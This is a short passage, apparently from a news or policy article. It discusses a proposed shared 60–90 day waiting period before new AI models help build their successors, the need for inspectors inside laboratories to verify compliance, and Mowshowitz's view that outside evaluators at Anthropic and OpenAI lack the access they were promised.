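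Under a shared waiting period, new models in both countries would have to wait the same 60–90 days before helping to build their successors, so neither country would lose much ground to the other. Each would need proof that the other was complying, which would require inspectors inside the laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators in, but Mowshowitz says the evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access the companies promised.
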